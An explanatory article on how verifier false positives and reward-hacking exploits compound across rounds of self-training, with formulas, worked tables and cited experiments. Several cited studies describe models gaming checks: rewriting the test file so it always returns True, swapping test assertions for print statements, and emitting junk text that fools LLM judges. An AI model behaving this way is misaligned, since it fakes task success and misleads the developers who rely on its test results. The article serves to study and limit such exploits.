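# How verifier false positives grow or fade over repeated rounds of self-training

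## What is a verifier false positive, and what is a round of self-training?

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using its own output. The model attempts a large set of problems, an automatic check called the verifier accepts some of the attempts and rejects the rest, and the model is then trained to imitate the accepted ones. Developers use self-training most for mathematics and programming, where checking is easy because a script can compare a final answer with an answer key or run a program against tests. The verifier can be a set of unit tests, an answer matcher, a proof checker or a second language model acting as judge.

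A verifier false positive is an attempt that the verifier accepts even though the work is wrong or the attempt passed the check by illegitimate means. In self-training, the accepted attempt becomes a training example, and the model trained on it writes the next round's attempts, so the mistake can affect later rounds.

### One round on a coding task

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest version of the loop. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran it on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. They began with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and trained it briefly on 300 known solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on a single try.

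1. Sample. The model wrote 8 programs for each of 1,500 training problems, 12,000 in all.
2. Run the tests. A program counted as accepted only if it passed every hidden unit test for its problem.
3. Keep what passes. For 527 of the 1,500 problems at least one program passed. The researchers kept 1,300 accepted programs.
4. Retrain. They fine-tuned the starting model on the kept programs together with the known solutions, which makes the model more likely to write programs like these.

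The retrained model solved 25.5% of the held-out problems. When the researchers sampled from it for a second round, they got at least one accepted program for 660 training problems.

Step 4 uses no information about why a program passed. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. For each problem, the new model assigns a rejected attempt probability zero and an accepted attempt its old probability divided by the share of attempts that pass. Real training only approximates this, but even the ideal case treats a false positive exactly like a correct program that passed.

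Easy problems produce far more accepted attempts than hard ones. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, kept 7,961 samples from 100 counting problems, and only 595 came from the hard third. Some developers therefore cap the number of samples per problem. In each round, some developers restart from the original model, while others continue from the latest one.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, in which a slow search procedure finds strong moves and a neural network learns to imitate them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to language models by keeping the written reasoning that ended in a correct answer. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reduced it to generating, filtering and retraining. Its method, ReST-EM, sampled 64 attempts per APPS problem and kept at most 10.

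### How pure are the accepted data?

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and it depends on the model as well as on these two rates.

Take a model that solves 20% of problems and a verifier with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 5%. Of 100 attempts, 20 are right and all of them pass. Of the 80 wrong ones, 4 pass. The accepted data hold 24 samples, 20 of them correct, so the precision is 83%. A verifier that is fooled by one wrong attempt in twenty has produced a training set in which one sample in six is bad. In general, with p for the share of attempts that are correct:

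precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If the model solved half the problems instead, the same verifier would give a precision of 95%. A low TPR also reduces precision when the FPR is above zero. If the verifier had rejected half of the 20 correct attempts, it would have accepted 10 correct samples and 4 wrong ones, and the precision would have dropped to 71%.

Error rates vary widely among real verifiers. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had a model write complete projects for the Godot game engine. A lenient check, which only opened the project and quit, accepted 887 of 888 candidates. A stricter check, which required the project to launch without errors, accepted 73. By the stricter standard, the lenient check has a TPR of 1, an FPR of 814 in 815, and a precision of 8%. Language models acting as judges fall somewhere in between. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,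 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of competition mathematics problems. If those are rates in the sense above, the judge's precision for the model that solves 20% would be 38%. A rule-based answer matcher had no false positives on the same problems, but it rejected 10.4% of the correct answers.

Precision matters because it largely determines how useful a batch of training data is. Zhou and colleagues held the number of added APPS samples at 1,300 and replaced correct programs with wrong ones. Fully correct data raised the held-out pass rate by 7.39 percentage points, while data in which half the programs were correct raised it by 3.59. The experiment measured how wrong samples dilute the data within one round of training, not whether they lead the model to produce more wrong samples in later rounds.

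Published reports use "false positive rate" for two different fractions. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, with a second suite of roughly a hundred tests per task. Zhang defines leakiness as the share of *passing* programs that fail the extra tests, which is one minus the precision, and reports a pooled figure of 15.3%. Gupta and Joshi describe the same figure as the share of *failing* programs that the original tests accept, which would be an FPR. For the model that solves 20%, with a TPR of 1, precision is 85% under Zhang's definition and 62% under Gupta and Joshi's.

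The second suite also has errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives that earned a reward while the main model trained on the original tests, and confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.6% of them. Many of the others were artifacts of a faulty extra test, an input that the task did not allow, or a timeout. Any count of false positives is relative to a better check, which may also have errors.

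### Three kinds of false positive

Gupta and Joshi define a verifier's error as random if, given whether an attempt is right, the chance of a mistaken verdict does not depend on the problem or the text. For example, a judging model might read a wrong proof and, because its answers are sampled at random, answer "correct" where on a second reading it would have answered "wrong". A model that trains on this proof picks up one bad proof, but it doesn't learn how to get other bad proofs accepted, because nothing in the text caused the mistake.

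A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Asked to simplify 16/64, it might strike out the two sixes and get 1/4. The answer matcher correctly accepts this, since it checks only the answer. Gupta and Joshi count such a case as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the answer. The issue dates back to STaR, which kept reasoning based only on whether the final answer was correct. One of its benchmarks offered five choices per question, so a random guess had a one in five chance of passing. For questions the model got wrong, STaR also showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw a substantial rise in solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

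An exploit is a repeatable way of passing the verifier without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment built around an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It can find an expression that works, or it can rewrite the test file so that the test always returns True. Rewriting the file works on every puzzle, so a model that learns the trick once can use it on all of them. The researchers did not have to plant this behaviour, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which they used to generate training examples, sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution.

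Zhang's wrong MBPP programs fit none of these descriptions well. They pass the weak tests every time, so they are not random slips. They also look like honest attempts, and Zhang found no trick in them. All 55 confirmed wrong programs from the largest persistent source of these errors were different from one another. The flaw is systematic but specific to the task.

### Filtering and rewarding

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the verdict as a filter. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses it as a reward, so the model also learns from rejected attempts. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt scores 1 or 0. An attempt's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each accepted attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected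 one about −0.6. Training then makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If all eight get the same verdict, every weight is zero and the group doesn't contribute to the update. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of accepted and rejected attempts separately. Training on accepted attempts resembles ordinary fine-tuning, while training on rejected ones moves probability from them to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model.

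Both methods make a false positive more likely. They treat false negatives, the right attempts that a verifier rejects, differently, because a filter only leaves them out while RLVR trains the model against them. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference on APPS. Under filtering, hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed the held-out result by only 0.03 points when the number of kept samples stayed the same, whereas making a quarter of the samples wrong lowered it by 1.58 points. Under GRPO, 69.6% of the model's own attempts were correct with a clean verifier, compared with 60.8% when the verifier rejected a quarter of the correct attempts and 62.9% when it accepted a quarter of the wrong ones.

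It is unclear how much training on rejected attempts helps. Chaudhry trained the same model on the same 73 problems with each method and got 77.8% test accuracy from GRPO and 66.9% from a single round of filtering. But *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on accepted samples alone was competitive with more elaborate algorithms. Part of the gap in Chaudhry's results may come from how often the model generates new attempts. Three rounds of filtering raised accuracy to 70.1%, but GRPO had drawn new samples 300 times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can also use both methods, applying rejection sampling even after RLVR.

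### Which share might grow?

The exploit share is the fraction of the model's attempts that use the exploit. It can differ greatly from the fraction of accepted samples that use it. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts pass by rewriting the test file and 20 others pass without the exploit, the exploit share is 2%, but exploits make up 2 of the 22 accepted samples, or about 9%.

When honest attempts nearly always pass, the share of accepted data that involves cheating is almost the same as the share of all attempts that cheat successfully. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples from o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed, and found that about 1.2% of these involved cheating. Because the filter removed so few examples, successful cheating must have been about as common among all the attempts. The hacking rates they report for models after training are instead shares of attempts.

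In each round, the verifier filters the model's attempts and the model is retrained on those that pass, so the share of exploits in the training data affects their share in the next round of attempts. Over several rounds, an exploit that began in 2% of attempts may grow, hold level or fade. Model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated data, is a related concern, but here a verifier selects the training data. The outcome therefore depends first on how much more often exploits pass than honest attempts do.

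## How does the share of exploits change from one round to the next?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempts. Ten use an exploit that always passes, and the other 990 are honest attempts, half of which pass. The verifier accepts 10 exploits and 495 honest attempts, so the share of exploits rises from 1% of all attempts to 2.0% of accepted ones (10 of 505). If retraining makes the model reproduce the accepted data exactly, 2.0% of its next attempts will use the exploit.

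The same arithmetic works for any number of types of attempt, as long as each type has its own pass rate:

new share = old share × pass rate of that type / average pass rate

The average pass rate is the fraction of all attempts that pass, here 505 in 1,000. A type of attempt gains share if it passes more often than average and loses share if it passes less often. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an attempt belongs to a type once we know that it passed. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) uses this argument to motivate training on successes. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved the same update for numerical rewards. Both papers assume that training can set each of the model's probabilities freely, which isn't true of real language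 models.

The rule doesn't specify what should count as a type, and whether an exploit grows once or keeps growing depends on that definition. The shares and pass rates in the examples that follow are hypothetical.

### If each output is its own type

The narrowest definition of a type is one particular program written for one particular problem. If the verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, every type has a pass rate of either 0 or 1.

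If a model's attempts are 1% exploits, 30% correct solutions and 69% failures that the verifier rejects, the average pass rate is 31%. After one ideal round, the failures are gone, and the attempts are 3.2% exploits (1/31) and 96.8% correct solutions. In the second round, on the same problems, every attempt passes, so the average pass rate is 1 and exploits stay at 3.2% however many rounds follow.

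The exploit share has tripled because the filter removed the failures, leaving exploits and correct solutions each with a larger share of the total. This increase happens once and does not compound. There is still one exploit for every 30 correct solutions, as there was at the start. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for generators trained on outputs that people select. In the limit, only the top-rated outputs survive, and they keep their original proportions relative to one another.

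However, the same calculation also implies that the model would solve every problem after a single round, apart from the few answers that are exploits. Liu and colleagues point out that this result, which follows from assuming unlimited samples, doesn't match practice. After a real round, Zhou and colleagues' coding model still failed about three quarters of the held-out problems. Treating outputs as types describes a model that has memorised which answers passed, which doesn't help it with problems it has not seen.

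### If each strategy is a type

Developers want training to teach ways of working that carry over to new problems. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) similarly groups a model's many possible answers to a prompt into a few "reasoning modes", such as recurring solution paths. Those modes are specific to one prompt, whereas an exploit like overwriting the test file works across problems.

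Whether models learn exploits as general strategies seems to depend on the model. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B on 371 coding examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%.

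A model can also take time to develop a habit of exploiting. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and measured how often it used types of exploit that were not in the training set. The rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. The share of reasoning traces with no exploit-related word, such as "cheat" or "bypass", fell from 62.5% at an early checkpoint with 56 successful exploits to 16.7% at a later one with 192. The early exploits looked like accidents, while the later ones looked more like a deliberate strategy. Because this experiment trained only on exploits, it shows that the change can happen, but not how quickly it would happen with mostly honest data.

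Now suppose there are only two strategies. The model uses the exploit in a share x of its attempts, and those attempts pass with probability a. It makes an honest effort in the remaining 1 − x, and those pass with probability s. After one round of ideal filtering and retraining, the selection rule gives:

new x = x × a / (x × a + (1 − x) × s)

new (1 − x) = (1 − x) × s / (x × a + (1 − x) × s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominator:

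new x / new (1 − x) = (a/s) × x / (1 − x)

The ratio x/(1 − x) is the odds of the exploit, so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Each round multiplies these odds by the growth factor a/s. If the pass rates stay the same for k rounds, the odds are multiplied by (a/s)^k. The exploit's share grows if the exploit passes more often than honest effort, shrinks if it passes less often, and stays the same if the two pass equally often.

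The growth factor depends as much on how often the verifier accepts honest attempts as on how often it accepts the exploit. In the earlier example, the model solves 20% of problems, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 24% of honest attempts, so an exploit that always passes has a growth factor of 4.2. If the verifier also rejected half of the correct attempts, the share of honest attempts it accepts, s, would drop to 14%, and the growth factor would rise to 7.1 with no change in the exploit.

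The earlier example with outputs as types fits the same formula. In the first round, 30 of every 99 non-exploit attempts passed, so s was about 0.30 and the growth factor was 3.3. After that round, every non-exploit attempt passed, so s was 1 and the exploit's share stopped growing. The two ways of counting differ only in how quickly the pass rate of non-exploit attempts rises to match the exploit's.

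### Three trajectories from a share of 1%

The table shows what happens to an exploit that starts in 1% of attempts under three sets of pass rates. In the last column, the honest pass rate s is 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98 in successive rounds.

| After round | a = 1, s = 0.5 | a = 0.3, s = 0.5 | a = 1, s rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.60% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.36% | 2.8% |
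| 3 | 7.5% | 0.22% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 0.13% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 0.08% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 0.05% | – |
| 7 | 56.4% | 0.03% | – |

With a = 1 and s = 0.5, the odds that an attempt is an exploit double every round. The share of exploits nearly doubles each round while it is small, then grows more slowly because it can't exceed 100%. By round seven, most attempts are exploits.

The pass rate barely reflects this growth early on. It rises only from 50.5% to 53.7% in the first three rounds, while the exploit share grows to seven times its starting value. After seven rounds the pass rate is 78.2%, which would look like excellent progress to anyone tracking only that number. But if every honest pass is a correct solution, the share of attempts that solve the problem has dropped from 49.5% to 21.8%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact training on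 successes never lowers the success rate. That guarantee still holds here, but a "success" is any attempt the verifier accepts, including incorrect solutions.

If an exploit passes the verifier 30% of the time (a = 0.3) and honest attempts pass 50% of the time (s = 0.5), each round multiplies the exploit's odds by 0.6, so it fades. An exploit spreads only if it passes more often than honest attempts do, which can happen when the problems are hard. With an honest pass rate of 10%, the same exploit's odds would triple each round.

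In the last column the exploit always passes, as in the first, but the model gets better at the honest task. The growth factors shrink from 2 towards 1 and together multiply the odds by about 3.6, so the share levels off near 3.5%. If s stayed at 0.98, the share would keep rising slowly, with the odds doubling about every 34 rounds, but few developers would run that many.

Zhou and colleagues' single round, with its gain of about five percentage points, suggests that s can rise slowly. If their held-out scores stand in for s, the growth factor of an exploit that always passes would have fallen from 4.9 to 3.9. Liu and colleagues find that the accuracy they can guarantee over repeated rounds has a ceiling below 100%. If s stalled at 0.8, an exploit that always passes would keep a growth factor of 1.25 and double its odds about every three rounds. Levelling off therefore requires s to get close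 to a, not just to improve.

The formula also shows that an exploit spreads much faster when the gap between pass rates is larger. Starting from 1%, an exploit with a growth factor of 2 makes up more than half of all attempts by round 7. With a factor of 1.25 it takes until round 21, and with 1.1 until round 49. Brun and Sun's bound on the number of rounds depends in the same way on the ratio between the best pass rate and the next best. Russo gives an extreme case with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the model starts by choosing each half the time, one round raises the better option's share only from 50% to 50.5%.

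Some experimental evidence supports this reasoning, though it comes from reinforcement learning rather than filtering. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using language models as judges. These judges sometimes accept junk such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The base model almost never wrote such things, so the researchers first planted 14 such patterns in its fine-tuning data. They then multiplied how often the starting model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it, which gives the numerator of the selection rule. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest product was the first to increase sharply. Ranking the patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in 6 of these runs, and ranking them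 by the model's starting rate alone did so in 2.

In another run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won an earlier run, and the product pointed to fake system messages as the next winner. But the judge accepted these messages only slightly more often than the starting model's outputs overall (30% versus 26%). Their share stayed flat, and a different pattern won. The researchers explain that a pattern's share grows on average only when the judge accepts it more often than the rest of its group.

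GRPO weights samples differently from a filter, so these runs can't confirm that the odds grow by exactly a/s. They do support the idea that an exploit's share grows only if the exploit appears in the model's attempts and passes more often than average.

### If the model learns only part of the way

Real training stops before the model matches the filtered data. A simple way to include this is to let retraining cover a fraction f of the distance between the old share and the share in the accepted data:

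next x = x + f × (share in accepted data − x)

While the exploit is rare, each round then multiplies its share by about 1 + f × (a/s − 1). If a/s = 2, the share grows by about 100% per round with full learning (f = 1) and 50% with half learning (f = 0.5). Early growth slows in proportion to f, but its direction doesn't change. For a = 1, s = 0.5 and f = 0.5, the share after each of the first seven rounds is 1.5, 2.2, 3.3, 4.8, 7.0, 10.0 and 14.1%. It passes one half in round 12, compared with round 7 under full learning, when it reaches 56.4%.

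This assumes that training moves every strategy the same fraction of the way, which gradient descent doesn't necessarily do. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model that has one adjustable score per option and takes a fixed number of gradient steps in each round. The first step changes an option's score in proportion to its current share times the gap between its own reward and the average. For an exploit with a = 1 and s = 0.5, that change is about 21 times as large at a share of 30% as at 1%. With only a few steps per round, a rare exploit could therefore grow much more slowly than the simple formula implies, then speed up once it was common.

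Wang and colleagues also prove a result for cases where the option with the highest reward starts out rare and there are at least two others. If the model draws new samples after every gradient step, it can get stuck for a long time near the option with the second-highest reward. It makes steady progress towards the highest-reward option if it takes enough steps on each batch to fit the filtered data closely. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit of reusing a batch, but if the highest-reward option is an exploit, close fitting makes the model adopt the exploit sooner.

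It's unclear how far this analysis applies to language models. A language model shares its parameters among strategies instead of storing a separate score for each, so a few examples of a rare exploit might change its behavior more or less than the analysis suggests. The paper leaves open which of its results hold in realistic settings.

### Why restarting from the base model doesn't remove the exploit

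Restarting from the original model in each round, instead of continuing from the latest weights as in the method that *WHALE* (2026) describes, may not remove exploits learned in earlier rounds.

Restarting from the base model each round doesn't lower the exploit's share, because the training data still contain the exploit. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, an exploit that the base model uses in 1% of round 1 attempts makes up 2.0% of the accepted data. The developer trains the base model on those data and gets a model that uses the exploit 2.0% of the time. This model writes the attempts for round 2, and 3.9% of the accepted ones are exploits. If the developer then returns to the base model and trains it on the round 2 data, the resulting model uses the exploit 3.9% of the time, the same as without a restart.

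The reason follows from Russo's definition of the ideal update as the model that best predicts the successful samples. The starting weights aren't part of that definition and affect only how close training gets to the ideal. To stop the compounding, the developer would also have to sample the attempts from the base model in every round. The accepted data would then contain 2.0% exploits each time, but the developer would lose the main benefit of running several rounds, which is that a better model solves problems the old one could not.

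An exploit can reach a model through data that a different model wrote. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, as summarised by Lyu and colleagues, about 1% of the examples from o4-mini showed cheating, which was enough for the behaviour to resurface when the model trained on them went through reinforcement learning.

Restarting affects the exploit share when learning is incomplete. Each round then begins at the base model's 1% and moves only a fraction f of the way to the share in the new data, so part of the original behaviour remains. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, the exploit share settles at about 1.5% if f is 0.25, at 7.3% if f is 0.5, and at 61% if f is 0.8. Light training from a fresh start can therefore limit an exploit that would otherwise take over, but it also limits honest gains, because the model moves only part of the way towards the good solutions. Ferbach and colleagues study a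 loop of the same form, where a fixed part of every training set comes from reference data. Adding clean data, or using a detector to remove exploits before training, limits exploits more directly.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The simple formula with a constant growth factor assumes fixed pass rates, a single exploit, a model that imitates the accepted data perfectly, and very large samples. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some lead the formula to overestimate the share of exploits while others lead it to underestimate.

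A forecast that assumes fixed pass rates is usually too high, because honest attempts tend to improve with training. If the developer adds harder problems each round, the honest pass rate s falls and the forecast is too low. The honest pass rate also differs between problems, so an exploit can have a large growth factor on hard problems while its share barely changes on easy ones.

The exploit's own pass rate can rise as well. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the test function. Both tried this from the first steps, but their own code failed the tests they wrote. By about step 10 they were shifting to honest solutions, which rarely worked either. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and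 this version became dominant. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models.

The value of a at the start of those runs suggested that the exploit would fade, and it did for a while before returning. "Rewriting the tests" was a family of methods with different pass rates, and a family's average pass rate rises as the versions that pass more often spread. Honest effort improves in the same way, so the growth factor depends on which of the two improves faster. Wu and Tang also varied how much honest success counted, by capping the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update. The lower the cap, the sooner the exploit returned. One of the two models kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to the exploit, while the other, which solved fewer, still did. These results are what we would expect if growth depended on the ratio of a to s, even though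 the training method was not a filter.

A forecast that assumes a single exploit underestimates the total share of exploits. Suppose one exploit starts at 1% of attempts and passes 80% of the time, a second starts at 0.1% and always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. The first exploit starts out ten times as common as the second, but the second gains on it by a factor of 1.25 per round and overtakes it in round 11. By then, the second exploit makes up about 43% of attempts, the first about 37%, and honest attempts about 21%. A forecast that tracked only the first exploit would miss more than half of the cheating.

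Lyu and colleagues saw takeovers of this kind. In each of four runs, they planted two patterns, one more common and the other accepted more often by the judge. In three runs, the common pattern began to spread rapidly first. The better-accepted one did so 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end of the run. In the fourth run, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the model's outputs, and the pattern that had spread first remained dominant. Once an exploit makes up most of the attempts, the average pass rate is close to the exploit's own, so only something that passes more often can still gain share.

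The assumption of perfect imitation mostly makes the forecast too fast, for the reasons given above, but it can also make the forecast too low in the long run. Under that assumption, honest failures disappear after one round of filtering. But training on accepted samples gives the model no direct signal to stop producing rejected ones. *SIFR* (2026) identifies this weakness in flow models, a class of generators used mostly for images. If language models also keep producing honest failures, s stays low and the exploit keeps its advantage for more rounds. Imitation can also generalize to new behavior, as it did when GPT-OSS took up exploits it had never seen in training. The selection rule leaves this out, since a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, whereas a real language model gives almost any text some small probability.

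Because each round has a finite number of attempts, an exploit's share can randomly land above or below its average. Rad and colleagues compare this effect to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. The typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts on average and the model makes 1,000 attempts, there is about a 37% chance that none uses the exploit in that round and about a 26% chance that two or more do. In the second case, the exploit starts with at least double the share that the formula assumes.

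## Why do exploits enter first through the hardest problems?

A model's honest pass rate can differ enormously between problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 attempts at each problem in subsets of two mathematics benchmarks and found many that the model solved only rarely. An exploit such as overwriting the test file works about as well on rarely solved problems as on easy ones, so it makes up a larger share of the attempts that pass.

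How much this matters depends on how the developer picks samples. Suppose the developer lets the model retry each problem until an attempt passes, then keeps that attempt. Each try is an exploit that passes with probability xa, an honest attempt that passes with probability (1 − x)s, or a failure, in which case the model tries again. Failures don't change the odds between the two ways of passing, so the probability that the kept sample is an exploit is

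xa / (xa + (1 − x)s)

This is the earlier selection rule applied to a single problem, with s now the honest pass rate on that problem. If the model uses an exploit in 1% of attempts whatever the value of s, and the exploit always passes, the probability that a passing attempt is an exploit is 1.1% at s = 0.9, about 50% at s = 0.01, and 100% at s = 0.

### A mixed set of easy and hard problems

In a hypothetical training set, 80% of problems have an honest pass rate of 0.9 and 20% have one of 0.01. The exploit again appears in 1% of attempts and always passes. If the model attempts every problem equally often and the developer pools all passing attempts, exploits make up 1.4% of the data. Half the accepted samples for the hard problems are exploits, but those problems supply only about one in 180 of all accepted samples.

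The result changes if the developer keeps the first success for each problem. One try per problem gives the same expected mix as pooling.

| Tries allowed per problem | Hard problems' share of kept data | Exploits' share of kept data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 64 | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 10.9% |

A hard problem's kept sample is an exploit about half the time, no matter how many tries it took. More tries increase the share of hard problems that have a kept sample, from about 15% with 8 tries to 72% with 64 and 100% with no limit. With no limit, each hard problem counts as much as each easy one, and the hard problems, which make up a fifth of the set, produce 92% of the exploits.

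A better verifier may not make up for this. Even if it caught half of the exploits, unlimited retries would produce a training set with 7.2% exploits, about five times the share from pooling with the original verifier. The gap is wider for rarer exploits. Pooling multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 1.4 here (a divided by the average of s). With unlimited retries and a very rare exploit, the multiplier is about 21 (a times the average of 1/s), and nearly all of that comes from the hard problems.

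Developers have good reasons to retry hard problems, though. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found that a data set built with equal tries per problem had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems. They instead sampled each problem, up to a limit on tries, until it had 40 correct answers or, in a second version, a number of correct answers proportional to its difficulty. Models trained on these data beat models trained with ordinary rejection sampling. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rising budget, with 2 tries for every problem, 10 more for those still unsolved and then 100 more.

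Tong and colleagues did not study exploits, but their two rules are easy to apply to the mixed set. If no problem reaches the limit on tries, collecting the same number of accepted answers for each problem gives 10.9% exploits, the same as unlimited retries. Collecting accepted answers in proportion to difficulty gives about 36%, because hard problems then supply 71% of the data.

The rule for choosing among passing attempts also affects how often exploits are kept. A baseline in *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) attempted each software task four times and kept the shortest successful attempt. If an exploit is always shorter than an honest solution, this rule keeps it whenever it appears. On an easy problem with s = 0.9, the chance of keeping an exploit from four tries would be 3.9%, compared with 1.1% if the first success were kept instead.

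### Evidence from repeated sampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar effect with ordinary bugs. They let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the original unit tests, then ran a larger test suite on it. The share of false positives, programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, grew as they allowed more attempts. They explain that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few tries, which left the hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gentle for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

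In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem and checked the final answers with an answer matcher. Three people with mathematics PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems. Where the first two attempts included both a pass and a failure, 28% of the accepted solutions were false positives. The figure was 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. These rates are high partly because the reviewers also counted solutions with correct answers but unsound reasoning as false positives. Two language models that reviewed larger samples found much lower rates, but they rose in the same order.

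Rao and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the correct answers in the answer key with "0". On those problems, a correct solution would normally fail, and a wrong one with the final answer "0" would pass. The model matched the false answer 4.3% of the time with two tries per problem and 28.1% with 16. If these are shares of the corrupted problems, they are roughly consistent with independent tries, for which 4.3% with two tries implies about 30% with 16.

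After four rounds of training on the corrupted key, however, the model was less accurate with two tries (12.7%) than with sixteen (19.1%). Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result with two tries to a shortage of usable training data, so when retries are limited, the harm from lost solutions can outweigh the benefit of fewer false positives.

### Acceptance rates and easy-to-hard training

Liu and colleagues' theory of self-training describes the same reweighting. For each question they define an acceptance rate α, the probability that a single attempt passes. If the developer allows m tries and keeps the first success, the question enters the training data with probability

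1 − (1 − α)^m

The paper proves that the number of tries per question, m, doesn't affect the expected mix of accepted answers to any one question. It changes only how much weight each question gets. Each question has some probability of getting at least one accepted answer in m tries. The paper's guarantee for the next model's score weakens as the ratio of the average probability to the lowest grows, so a few nearly unsolvable questions can make it useless. More tries bring this ratio down towards 1. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.5% and after three rounds reached 30.7% with one try per question, 31.5% with four and 32.9% with sixteen.

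In the mixed set, this ratio falls from 36 with one try to 1.3 with 64, while the exploit share rises from 1.4% to 8.6%. Liu and colleagues' formula suggests that the retries that strengthen the guarantee also let in more exploits. They don't draw this inference themselves, because their analysis of mathematical reasoning treats every accepted answer as correct.

The theory also compares training on a fixed mixture of problems with an easy-to-hard curriculum, which uses one difficulty level per round. The curriculum has the better guarantee when each level is moderately harder than the last and the model attempts enough questions. In tests on ten types of mathematics problem, a schedule that kept some problems of every level in each round beat the one-level-per-round curriculum on nine.

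The effect of this ordering on exploits is again inferred, and it depends on whether honest skill carries over from easy problems to hard ones. In the example, a first round on easy problems alone would raise the exploit share only from 1% to 1.1%. If that round also raised the honest pass rate on hard problems from 0.01 to 0.1, exploits would make up about 10% of the data in a second round on hard problems. If the easy round taught the model nothing useful for the hard ones, they would make up 53%. Pooling would not lower that share, because the second round would have no easy samples to dilute the exploits. Moderate steps in difficulty should therefore help here as well, because they let the honest pass rate rise before the model reaches the hardest problems.

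### When every pass is an exploit

At s = 0, any accepted sample must be an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests this case. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and uses a language model to change the unit tests so that they contradict the written specification. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the specification implies 4. In the other, the tests require both values at once. The instructions tell models to follow the specification and to stop and report flawed tests, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

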